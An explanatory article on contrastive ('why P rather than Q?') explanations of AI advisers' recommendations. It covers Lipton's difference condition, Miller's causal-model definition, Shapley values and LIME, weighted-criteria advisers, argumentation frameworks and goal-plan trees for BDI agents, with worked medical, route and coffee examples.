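# Contrastive explanations of AI advisers' recommendations

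## What a contrastive explanation of advice is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" When an AI adviser (a system that recommends an option to a person who makes the final decision) proposes one option and the person had another in mind, a contrastive explanation gives only the reasons for recommending the first over the second. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, already let its users ask "Why didn't you do X?", as Miller recounts in *Contrastive explanation* (2021). Interest has grown since, partly because many newer advisers are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them, and the subject is now part of a research field called explainable AI, or XAI.

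Suppose an adviser reads a patient's record and recommends antibiotic P, while the doctor expected antibiotic Q. In this simplified example, the adviser looks at only two entries in the record: whether the infection is bacterial or viral, and whether kidney function is normal or reduced. It recommends no antibiotic for a viral infection. For a bacterial infection, it recommends Q if kidney function is normal and P if it is reduced, because the kidneys have to clear Q from the body. This patient has a bacterial infection and reduced kidney function.

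Treatment P is the recommended option. Treatment Q is the foil, the alternative that the person asking compares it with. The foil depends on who is asking. A colleague who wanted to wait and see might ask why P rather than no antibiotic. The answer would then be that the infection is bacterial, which wouldn't explain to the first doctor why P is better than Q.

### The implied "rather than"

In practice the doctor may simply ask "why P?" without naming a foil. In *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), the psychologist Denis Hilton argues that every why-question has an implicit one. People compare what happened with a case in which it did not happen, pick out the factor on which the two cases differ, and leave what the cases share in the background. His example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan. If the contrast is a conventional campaign, the explanation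 is the lives that would have been lost in such a campaign. The state of war between the two countries was also necessary for the decision, but it has no explanatory value because it holds in both cases. If the contrast is North Korea in 1951, the explanation is that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed this work in philosophy and psychology for computer scientists and made the strongest form of the claim, that an explanation always answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. Part of the argument is that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and a surprised person had expected something else, which is the foil.

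The claim that why-questions are always contrastive is open to dispute. The survey itself cites Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that the answer should then be an unbroken causal story with no contrast. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose account of contrast most of the XAI literature follows, makes the weaker claim that many why-questions are contrastive. The weaker claim is enough for advice. A doctor who expected Q has a foil whether or not she names it, but one with no view of her own may want the whole list of reasons. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found that laypeople do not always prefer contrastive explanations.

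An unstated foil does create a practical problem, since the explainer has to guess it. According to Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, people do so mainly by considering what could have happened instead. Falling back on "why P rather than not-P?" helps little because, as Lipton showed, answering it amounts to giving all the causes of P.

### Lipton's difference condition

An event has many causes, so a contrastive answer needs a rule for choosing among them. Lipton's 1990 rule, the difference condition, requires the answer to cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", in the wording that Miller quotes. The letters stand for events, so in the example P is the event that the adviser recommends treatment P, and not-Q is its failure to recommend treatment Q. The difference consists of a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q.

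Reduced kidney function passes the test because it is a cause of the recommendation and the corresponding event for Q, a normal kidney reading, is absent from the record. The bacterial infection is also a cause, since the adviser would have recommended no antibiotic for a virus. But it fails the test because the corresponding event for Q is also a bacterial infection, which is present. "The patient has a bacterial infection" is therefore true and causally relevant, but it does not explain why the adviser preferred P to Q.

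David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, that an explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. His example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash had invited him, and that explains the choice. His wish to go where he had good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The same problem can arise with medical advice. "A professional guideline endorses P" passes Lewis's test even if an equally good guideline endorses Q. Lipton's condition rejects this explanation because Q has a corresponding endorsement.

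Lipton argued that people can answer "why P rather than Q?" while knowing much less than they would need to fully explain both P and not-Q. He was replying to Dennis Temple, who argued in 1988 that the question just means "why P and not Q?", which would require a full explanation of both halves. Miller illustrates Lipton's reply with a program that sorts pictures of insects. Someone who knows only that the insect in a picture has four wings cannot fully explain why the program labelled it a bee, since the label also depends on legs, eyes and stinger. She can still explain why the program chose bee rather than fly, because in its scheme a fly has two wings. This matters for AI advisers, where the explainer often has only partial knowledge of the system.

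The difference condition has gaps, and Lipton lists several himself. He doesn't define a "corresponding" event, though in practice it is usually clear. He also doesn't say what to do when some differences favour one option and some favour the other, which is normal for an adviser that adds up pros and cons. If Q were cheaper and the adviser took cost into account, the two treatments would differ on kidneys, in favour of P, and on price, in favour of Q. Price would make the adviser less likely to recommend P, so it would hardly be a cause of the recommendation, but a doctor might well want to know that the adviser considered price and that it was outweighed.

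### Three answers to one question

The doctor's question could receive any of these replies:

- Unilateral: "The infection is bacterial and the patient's kidney function is reduced."
- Counterfactual: "If the infection were viral, the recommendation would be no antibiotic."
- Contrastive: "The patient's kidney function is reduced, and Q requires normal kidneys."

The term "unilateral" comes from Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A unilateral explanation lists the reasons for the recommended option without comparing that option with an alternative. The reply above contains the reason the doctor needs, but the list doesn't show which of the two entries counted against Q, so she has to work that out herself.

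A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the recommendation to change. The one above is correct but useless to this doctor, because the change leads to an option she was not asking about. A more useful counterfactual would be "if kidney function were normal, the recommendation would be Q", which gives nearly the same information as the contrastive reply. The two kinds of explanation therefore overlap. Buçinca and colleagues note that they are distinct when there are several options but harder to tell apart when there are only two, since any change of recommendation then leads to the foil.

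Miller complains that most programs built to answer "why not?" questions produce counterfactuals and never explicitly use the difference between the fact and the foil. Printing two complete explanations side by side, one for P and one for Q, does not meet the difference condition either, because the reader still has to work out how they differ.

Researchers use "contrastive explanation" to mean different things. *ReasonX* (2026) uses the term only for a data instance similar to the one in question but with a different predicted outcome, which most others call a counterfactual. In the branch of XAI that works with logical proofs, a contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose change can alter the output (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026). Under that definition the antibiotic adviser has two contrastive explanations, kidney function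 alone and type of infection alone, since changing either one can move the recommendation away from P. The second is the shared reason that Lipton's condition excludes. The logical definition doesn't specify a particular foil and requires only that the output become something other than P.

### The formal version

Miller's 2021 paper turns the difference condition into a definition that a program could check. It uses structural causal models, in which each variable gets its value from a function of other variables. One can override a variable's value and compute the effect on the others. The antibiotic adviser's output is one of these variables, and its function is the three-part rule given earlier. The model only needs to describe how the adviser computes its recommendation, not how infections or kidneys behave.

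An actual cause of an event, in the definition of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that Miller builds on, is a set of variable values that satisfies three tests: the values and the event both occur, changing the values (while holding some other variables fixed if need be) would undo the event, and the set contains nothing superfluous. A partial cause is any part of such a set. Let φ be the fact and ψ the foil. A contrastive cause is then a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, the same variables with two different sets of values, such that:

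1. X = x is a partial cause of φ in the actual situation.
2. ψ is false in the actual situation.
3. There is some hypothetical setting of the model's variables under which X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
4. X = x and X = y have no value in common. (This is the difference condition.)
5. X is as large as it can be while meeting the first four conditions.

Under the definition, the answer to the doctor's question is ⟨kidney function = reduced, kidney function = normal⟩. The pair cannot include type of infection, because the type would have to be "bacterial" on both sides, which condition 4 does not allow.

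Whether a cause explains something depends on what the person asking already knows. Miller represents this knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible, and requires an explanation to cite something she was uncertain about. Oddly, this means that citing a patient's reduced kidney function does not explain the recommendation to a doctor who has read the chart, because she already knows about it. Miller works through a similar case from automated planning, where the basic definition gives no explanation because the person could have inferred everything from what she knew. His more general definition covers people who do not know how the system works, and allows the explanation to cite part of the model itself, such as the rule that excludes Q when kidney function is reduced. This is probably the more common situation with advice, since the doctor knows her patient but not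 how the adviser works.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that Miller's definition inherits problems from an early definition by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern has since revised. In one of their examples, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the person asking considers every combination of the two possible. The early definition yields no explanation of the fire, although "lightning" and "a dropped match" are both obvious candidates. In a variant where the match starts a fire only if benzine has been spilled, the definition yields explanations that include irrelevant details, such as "lightning and no dropped match". McAreavey and Liu replace the early definition with two later ones and keep Miller's contrast between fact and foil.

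Miller also distinguishes "rather than" questions from "but" questions. A "rather than" question compares the adviser's recommendation with a hypothetical alternative, the foil. A "but" question compares two recommendations that the adviser made, as in "Why P for this patient, but Q for the patient I saw last week?" or "Why P today, but Q before the software update?" In the second example, the explanation may be a change to the adviser rather than anything about the patient.

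### What an explainer can get at

Someone writing a contrastive explanation needs to find the difference between P and Q, and the methods they can use depend on their access to the adviser. Five levels of access cover most cases.

1. The adviser's internals. The explainer can read the rules, weights or learned values that produce the recommendation. In the example, they would find the rule about kidneys and quote it.
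2. A model of the task, plus the ability to solve it again. The explainer has a description of what each option does and which outcomes matter, together with a program that finds the best option. They can force Q into the solution and see what gets worse. The result describes the task, and it describes the adviser only so far as the adviser works from the same model.
3. Query access. The explainer can send the adviser new inputs and see its outputs, without seeing how it works inside. They can change "reduced" to "normal" in the patient's record and watch the recommendation move to Q.
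4. Past logs only. The explainer has records of earlier patients and recommendations and cannot try anything new. If nearly all the patients with reduced kidney function were also old, the logs may not show which of the two the adviser responded to.
5. The adviser's own words. An adviser that produces text can receive the question "why not Q?" directly. Its reply is one more output of the same system, and may or may not describe how the recommendation came about.

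These can occur together. For example, a company that sells access to a language model typically gives its customers both query access and the model's own words.

### Surrogates, LIME and Shapley values

Three general-purpose techniques recur wherever the explainer cannot read the adviser directly. None of them was designed around a foil.

A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to the adviser's inputs and outputs and explains in place of the adviser. The explainer collects many patient records, notes what the adviser recommended for each, and trains, for example, a small decision tree to reproduce those recommendations. Past logs are enough, but an explainer who can query the adviser can choose more informative records. The tree is easy to read, but the adviser may reach its recommendations in a very different way, and a surrogate that fits well on ordinary patients may fail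 on unusual ones.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate around a single case. It makes many altered copies of this patient's record, obtains the adviser's score for P on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to those scores, choosing coefficients that make the weighted squared errors small. These coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on reduced kidney function means that, for patients like this one, reduced kidney function raised the score for P. LIME needs query access. Its results depend on how it alters the record and how it measures resemblance, and two runs can give different coefficients because the copies are random. Ignatiev and colleagues object more generally that explainers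 relying on local surrogates or altered inputs offer no guarantee about the classifier itself.

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In XAI, the inputs are the team and the adviser's score is the winnings. One starts from a baseline patient, switches the inputs one at a time to the real patient's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. These changes depend on the order of switching, so one averages them over every possible order. With n inputs and v(S) for the score when only the inputs in S have their real values, the share of input i is the sum, over every set S that excludes i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

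Some made-up scores show how the method works and what it misses. Suppose the adviser divides 100 points among the options. With a bacterial infection, P gets 70 and Q gets 30 if kidney function is reduced, and the reverse if it is normal. With a virus, "no antibiotic" gets all 100. The baseline patient has a virus and normal kidneys, so P starts at 0. Changing the infection to bacterial first adds 30 points to P, and then changing kidney function to reduced adds 40. In the other order, the kidney change adds nothing and the infection change adds 70. The infection therefore averages 50 and the kidneys 20, so the infection gets the larger number even though it is a reason for Q as well as P.

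This is why Buçinca and colleagues count both LIME and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, as unilateral. A simple change brings the foil in: apply the same procedure to the score for P minus the score for Q. The infection then gets 0 and the kidneys get 40. (The shared reason cancels exactly only because the scores are so tidy. With messier ones it can keep part of the credit.)

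Computing exact Shapley values requires the score for every subset of the inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of subsets. Two inputs have 4 subsets, 20 have 1,048,576, and 30 have more than a billion. At a thousand queries a second, the calculation for one patient takes about 17 minutes with 20 inputs and more than 12 days with 30. Practical tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets or use the structure of particular models. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees, but they require access to the tree.

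### Measuring an explanation

Fidelity is how often an explanation, or the simplified model behind it, correctly predicts what the adviser recommends. If a surrogate agrees with the adviser on 950 of 1,000 test patients, its fidelity is 95%. Fidelity measures agreement with the adviser, not whether the advice is right, so a surrogate that reproduces a bad adviser's recommendations has high fidelity. A high score can also be misleading. If the adviser recommends P to 95% of patients, a surrogate that always predicts P scores 95% but can't be used to answer any questions about Q. For contrastive explanations, it would help to know the fidelity on cases near the boundary between the recommended option and the foil, which the overall average may not reflect.

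Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires that the reasons cited are the ones that produced the recommendation. If the adviser ignores kidney function and recommends P to everyone over 75, an explanation that cites kidney function could predict most of its recommendations, since many old patients have weak kidneys, and still be false. Someone who can query the adviser can test the explanation by submitting the case of a 40-year-old with reduced kidney function. Such a test shows which inputs matter, but not how the adviser processes them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A doctor may be content with a sound justification for P, but she should not rely on it to predict what the adviser will recommend to the next patient.

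Her ability to make that prediction is a separate measure. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes prediction tasks as a promising way to study people's understanding of an AI system, especially when followed by interviews. In a contrastive version, researchers would show the doctor a new patient and ask whether the adviser will choose P or Q. Unlike measuring fidelity, this requires human participants, and an explanation that predicts the adviser perfectly can still do badly if it is too long or technical for people to use.

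Length is easy to count, in words or in the number of reasons cited. Contrastive explanations should be shorter because they omit whatever the two options share. Generation time is the computing time needed to produce one explanation, not including the time the doctor needs to read it and decide. Reported times are easy to misread because some methods do most of their computation in advance. A decision-tree surrogate may take hours to fit and then produce each explanation almost instantly, while LIME needs no such preparation but runs a new batch of queries for every patient.

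## Advisers that score options on weighted criteria

The easiest adviser to explain scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, and recommends the option with the highest total. Decision analysts call this an additive value model. If w_i is the weight of criterion i and u_i(A) is option A's score on it, the total is U(A) = Σ w_i u_i(A). The weights usually add up to 1, and the scores run from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best.

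The contrast between A and a foil B is then a subtraction:

U(A) − U(B) = Σ w_i (u_i(A) − u_i(B))

Each term in the sum is one criterion's contribution to the preference for A over B. It is positive if A does better on that criterion, negative if B does, and zero if they score the same. Shared reasons therefore drop out of the sum, as Lipton's difference condition requires. Lipton left open what to do when some differences favour one option and some the other. Here the differences are all in the same units, so one can add them.

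Suppose a route planner recommends route A, and the traveller had expected route B.

| Criterion | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Total | | 0.67 | 0.64 | +0.03 |

The contrastive explanation is that A is faster, which just outweighs its higher cost and slightly lower comfort. A unilateral explanation would list the 0.45 points that A earned for time, the 0.12 for cost and the 0.10 for comfort. All three are positive, so cost and comfort look like reasons to take A, when both are reasons to take B.

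The formula also gives a counterfactual: the planner would recommend B if A's time score were below 0.84. Cost and comfort give A 0.22 points, so A needs another 0.42 from time to match B's total of 0.64, and a time score of 0.84 gives it those points.

The explainer must have access to the adviser's weights and scores. Its explanation is then completely faithful, because it only reorders the adviser's own arithmetic. Generating it takes negligible time, since each criterion needs one subtraction and one multiplication. It is harder to keep the explanation short and make the numbers meaningful to the reader.

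### Shortening the answer

An adviser with 30 criteria would produce an explanation with up to 30 terms. A common way to shorten it is to cite only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. One finds this set by adding up the disadvantages, then adding up the advantages, largest first, until their sum is greater.

In *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, Ouerdane (2026) compares two options on seven yes-or-no criteria. The recommended option has four advantages, worth 77, 52, 41 and 37 points, and one disadvantage, worth 128. Citing the two largest advantages is enough to explain the recommendation, because they total 129. Ouerdane also describes a stricter rule, under which the cited advantages must still outweigh the other option's points if a criterion left out of the explanation had favoured that option.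 The explanation must then cite the advantages worth 77, 52 and 41. They total 170, more than the 165 points the other option would have if the 37-point criterion had favoured it too.

Neither rule helps much when the decision is close. In another of Ouerdane's examples, one student beats another by 126 points in biology, 40 in forensic pathology and 36 in genetics, but loses by 70 in chemistry, 60 in diagnosis and 54 in epidemiology. The advantages total 202 and the disadvantages 184, so the smallest sufficient set contains all three advantages. Ouerdane splits the comparison into smaller trade-offs. The better biology grade outweighs the worse grades in diagnosis and epidemiology, and the better grades in forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh the worse chemistry grade. This explanation is no shorter, but it doesn't mention weights, and the reader can dispute one trade-off while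 accepting the other.

Finding such trade-offs is easy if each one sets a single advantage against a single disadvantage. With larger groups the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It seems manageable at realistic sizes, since Ouerdane plots the time to find a shortest explanation for up to 40 criteria on an axis that ends at about 0.4 seconds. Some comparisons can't be split into such trade-offs. Trade-offs with a single criterion on at least one side were enough for more than 90% of the comparisons in synthetic data, and for more than 99% of those made by a model that predicts whether a tumour is malignant. The method applies to that model because it adds up weighted inputs, even though it learned the weights from patient data.

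Belahcene, Labreuche and Maudet (2015) instead connect the two options by a chain of simple swaps, each of which the person should find acceptable. They show that the number of swaps needed has no general limit, but is limited if every criterion is yes-or-no.

### Klein and Shortliffe

Most of these ideas go back to the 1980s. In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) noted that doctors found computer-based decision analysis of little use because its advice was hard to explain without mathematics, although human analysts managed to do so. Edward Shortliffe, who had created MYCIN, was also on the thesis committee of David Klein, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania.

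For *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) began by asking people how they justified their choices. He gave twelve computer operators at IBM a problem in which a large print job was filling the system's queue while its printer was broken. They ranked the possible fixes and explained why one was better than another. When asked why waiting was better than installing a new printer, one operator said "cost!" When asked why copying the job to tape was better than waiting, he mentioned speed. He presumably cared about both cost and speed throughout, but he mentioned only what separated the two options he was comparing.

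Klein's planned program was to imitate this. Its WHY NOT command would compare the recommendation with a foil the user named, and its WHY command, which took no foil, would compare it with the two runners-up. If the recommended option was at least as good on every criterion, the program would just report that. Otherwise it would compute the contributions and, in reply to WHY, add up the largest advantages until they outweighed the disadvantages.

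In his worked example, the program recommends moving the job to the user's own disk. Compared with a printer that uses expensive paper, the disk scores 0.15 worse on turnaround time, 0.12 better on cost and 0.08 better on clearing the queue quickly. The cost advantage alone is too small to outweigh the slower turnaround, so the answer cites both advantages. Compared with a slow, cheap printer, the disk scores 0.10 worse on turnaround time and 0.12 better on clearing the queue. That advantage is enough, so the answer leaves out a further 0.05 for better paper. A reply to WHY NOT would also mention the main disadvantage.

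Klein worded the explanations using sentence templates with blanks for the options, the criteria and words such as "slightly" and "much". He chose these words from the difference in scores before weighting, which can mislead. In the route example, B leads by 0.5 on cost and A leads by 0.4 on time. B's lead would get at least as strong a word as A's, so the traveller couldn't tell why A won. The dialogues in the proposal were hypothetical, worked out by hand before Klein had built the program.

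Klein and Shortliffe published the finished framework in 1994 as *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice*. Klein's book *Decision-Analytic Intelligent Systems* (2013) describes a vocabulary of more than 100 terms for talking about choices, based partly on recorded conversations. It also describes VIRTUS, a program that uses many of those terms. Klein and his colleagues used VIRTUS to build three advisers, for running a computer centre, judging clinical research and choosing software. A user who found an explanation unconvincing could correct the part of the model behind it and get a new explanation.

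Later work took two ideas for selecting reasons from the 1994 framework. The first is a measure of how "compelling" a criterion is, which Carenini and Moore (1999) adapted in *Tailoring Evaluative Arguments to User's Preferences*. Their measure is the larger of the points an option earns on the criterion and the points it misses. Route A earns 0.12 points on cost and misses 0.18, so cost is a weakness with a score of 0.18 on this measure. The second idea is to mention only criteria that stand out from the rest on the measure. Carenini and Moore compare a single option with an imaginary worst and best, so their explanation is unilateral unless someone adds a foil. They say the 1994 work did not address language, and they took their wording methods from computational linguistics.

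*A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* identifies a different weakness in the earlier research, which had not formally justified which arguments an explanation should include. Its own rules for selecting arguments depend on how close the decision is.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

One can fairly object that the weights and scores are arbitrary. Ouerdane points out that "0.7 on price" means nothing by itself, because whoever built the scale chose its starting point and unit size. She replies that people find differences between options easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

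The arithmetic supports part of this reply. Adding 0.1 to every route's time score raises A's total to 0.72 and B's to 0.69, but time still contributes +0.20 to the contrast. Doubling all the time scores and halving the weight on time to 0.25 also leaves every contribution unchanged, even though the new weight looks like a different opinion about time. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary choices of starting point and unit, whereas a bare list of weights and scores does.

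The contrast doesn't show that the trade-off between time and cost is right. Moving about 0.033 of weight from time to cost makes the two routes tie, and few people could say whether their weight for time is 0.50 or 0.47. But a traveller can at least use the contrast to judge whether the time saved is worth the extra money and the small loss of comfort. If it isn't, the weights are wrong for this traveller. They may also be wrong for the occasion. Klein expected to need different weights when the print queue was nearly full, because an operator would then care less about one user's convenience.

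Treating +0.20 as larger than −0.15 also requires scores that measure how strongly someone prefers one level to another, not just which one they prefer. According to *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), the standard ways of building additive models assume this through two extra conditions, difference independence and difference consistency, and many analysts don't fully appreciate their role. Difference independence means, for example, that saving ten minutes is worth the same on a comfortable route as on an uncomfortable one. If that is false, the explanation still describes the adviser's calculation correctly, but the calculation misrepresents the traveller's preferences.

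The psychological half of the reply, that comparisons are easier for people, has less support here. Ouerdane argues that people compare options directly, criterion by criterion, whereas the model computes two totals and compares those. Klein's interviews fit this, but they show how twelve people explained choices, not how well anyone understood an explanation. The operators also volunteered statements about importance, such as "Time in operations is very important", so people may want explanations to describe the weights in words.

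### When the criteria interact

In a plain sum, the amount each criterion contributes doesn't depend on the other scores, but many advisers don't work that way. For example, a positive test may matter only because it makes a diagnosis more likely, which favours one treatment and counts against another.

*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) extends the subtraction to advisers of this kind. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework is a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower to give its final strength. The options are arguments too, and the adviser recommends the strongest. To explain why it recommends A rather than B, one takes each remaining argument's influence on A and subtracts its influence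 on B.

Yin and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this is the only way to combine the two influences that meets three requirements. First, swapping A and B must change only the sign. Second, an argument that influences A but not B must keep its full influence. Third, the explanation of A over B must equal that of A over C plus that of C over B. With 30 possible treatments there are 870 ordered pairs to compare, but because of the third requirement, the program only has to compute 29 of them for each argument and can get the rest by addition.

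The theorem doesn't settle how to measure influence. Yin and colleagues try three methods: removing the argument, changing its base score very slightly, and computing its Shapley value. In a plain sum, removal and Shapley values give the same numbers. When arguments interact, the two can differ, and each of the three methods has a guarantee that the others lack. Deleting an argument that the removal method scores as positive always shrinks A's lead over B. Scores from slight changes correctly predict the effects of other slight changes. Shapley values add up to the whole lead, after a correction for how the two options affect each other.

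Their medical example, which they simplified and did not validate clinically, recommends antiviral therapy (strength 0.3564) over antibiotics (0.2368). Asthma counts against both treatments, so it scores well below zero in the explanation of either one but close to zero in the contrast. A raised white blood cell count has little influence on the antiviral's score, so it would look unimportant in an explanation of the antiviral alone. In the contrast, it is the symptom that counts most against the antiviral, because it favours antibiotics.

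The other test has a known answer. Yin and colleagues took the COMPAS data on American criminal defendants and changed many of the labels to make African-American defendants appear riskier. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated it into an argumentation framework, with neurons as arguments and connections as support or attack. For 141 defendants whom the network correctly labelled "medium" risk, changing only their race to Caucasian turned the prediction into "low". On average, explanations of "medium" alone ranked race 5.16 among eight inputs, while explanations of "medium rather than low" ranked it 2.62. This is probably because race pushes defendants up from low to medium and also from medium to high, so it has little net effect on the score for "medium".

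This is good evidence that the foil matters, though a mean rank of 2.62 means that other inputs often ranked above the one the researchers knew could flip the prediction. The method requires every argument and connection in the framework, or every weight in the network. Yin and colleagues note that slight changes take much less computation than Shapley values, but they report no generation times and have not yet run their planned user study. Labreuche and Fossier derive another measure of influence, for models that arrange their criteria in a tree, in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*.

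### When the preferences are learned

In the systems described so far, somebody has written down the weights or learned them from data with known answers. Other systems have to learn what a person wants by showing them two candidates at a time and asking which is better, a method called preferential Bayesian optimisation. An engineer designing a battery, for example, might choose between pairs of designs until the system can roughly estimate how she weighs capacity against cost. The system learns one model that predicts a design's outcomes and another that predicts how much the person will like them.

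Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Comparative Explanations*, built MOLONE to help the person choose between the two candidates. It works as follows:

1. Pick many points close to each candidate.
2. Use the two models to predict the outcomes at those points and how much the person would like them.
3. Measure how strongly each input affects the predicted outcomes, and how strongly each outcome affects the predicted liking.
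4. Compare these sensitivities. An input or outcome that matters more near A than near B counts as a reason for A, and one that matters less counts as a reason against it.
5. Show the reasons for and against both candidates in a table.

MOLONE deliberately makes no recommendation, so it is more an aid to choosing than an adviser. It also doesn't generalise the additive formula. In the route example, the total's sensitivity to time, cost or comfort is that criterion's weight (0.5 for time), which is the same for both routes, so MOLONE's comparison of the criteria would find no difference between A and B. A high sensitivity doesn't necessarily count in a candidate's favour either, since small changes in an outcome can matter a great deal where the candidate does badly.

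Chakraborty and colleagues report high fidelity, but they use the word differently from the rest of the literature. In 40 runs on each of three standard test problems, they had a simulated user choose whichever candidate had the higher importance scores on the outcomes that mattered, and recorded how good the designs became over 32 choices. This user did about as well as one that always chose correctly, and generally better than users that made 6, 8 or 10 mistakes, although on one problem it only matched the user that made 6. These results show that the scores can guide the search well, but not how often they predict which candidate the learned model prefers.

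Five AI researchers also tried the system on one of the test problems. Each made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them. The mean quality of the result was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them, which matched the simulated user that always chose correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues call the difference statistically significant and describe the comparison as between groups, but the same five people did both tasks in the same order, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. The participants also knew that the goal was to maximise the first three outcomes and could see both candidates' outcomes, so they could have found the better candidate by adding up three numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues did not report how long MOLONE took to generate an explanation or how long people took to decide.

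## An agent with explicit goals, beliefs and plans

A weighted sum can explain a single choice among complete options. Other systems choose one action after another to reach a goal, and the reason for an action may be a choice made several steps earlier. If a programmer has written down the goals, the possible plans and the conditions for using them, an explainer can still read the reasons directly.

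Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are the standard example. Here, the psychological words are technical terms. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "Ann is in her office". A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has started to carry out. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition under which it applies and a list of steps.

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a method for answering "why did you do X instead of F?" about these agents. The paper's agents carry out the actions themselves, but the method would work the same way if they proposed each action and a person decided whether to take it.

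### The goal-plan tree

The method represents the agent's program as a tree, with the main goal at the top, ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the tips. Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee, which he takes from earlier work by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
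    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Fetch own card, if it has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Make the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
    - Go to Ann's office, take a coffee pod, make the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if it has money (in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, collect the coffee

At some points in the tree, the agent must do everything below that point, either in a fixed order or in any order. At others, it must choose one branch. The choice may be free, or the agent may have to check the branches in a fixed order and take the first one whose condition holds. In a third type of choice, the branches' conditions can never hold at the same time. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which it makes true. For example, having money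 is a precondition of paying, and being at the shop is a postcondition of going there.

### Desires, beliefs and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain their own choices with three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs and "valuings", his term for reasons that express liking or preference. Winikoff's method starts at the action being explained and works up the tree, collecting all three.

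- Desires are the goals above the action. The method leaves out goals at which the agent had to choose a branch, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
- Beliefs include the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, unless an earlier step made them true. They also include the conditions on the branches the agent took, and the failed conditions that ruled out other branches.
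- Valuings come from free choices. If another branch was available and the agent did not take it, the method reports that the agent preferred the branch it took.

People seem to favour explanations that include valuings. In one survey by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour, and their top two both included valuings. In a second survey, about a software assistant, including a valuing raised an explanation's rank more than including any other component.

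Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and made coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full answer contains six reasons. The last two columns of the table show which reasons remain when the person names a foil.

| Reason | Kind | "…rather than borrow a card?" | "…rather than go to the shop?" |
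|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Dropped | Kept |
| It had its own card | Belief | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Dropped | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Dropped | Kept |

### What a foil removes

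Naming a foil filters the reasons in an explanation. The paths from the top of the tree to the action X and to the foil F start together and then split. The method drops the reasons that come from the shared part, except those about the choice at the point where the paths split. If A(X) is the set of nodes above X, goals and branch conditions come only from the nodes in A(X) that are not in A(F). Reasons about choices come from those nodes and from the lowest node above both X and F.

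The method also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff argues that someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing that surprised them, so they need no explanation of what came before.

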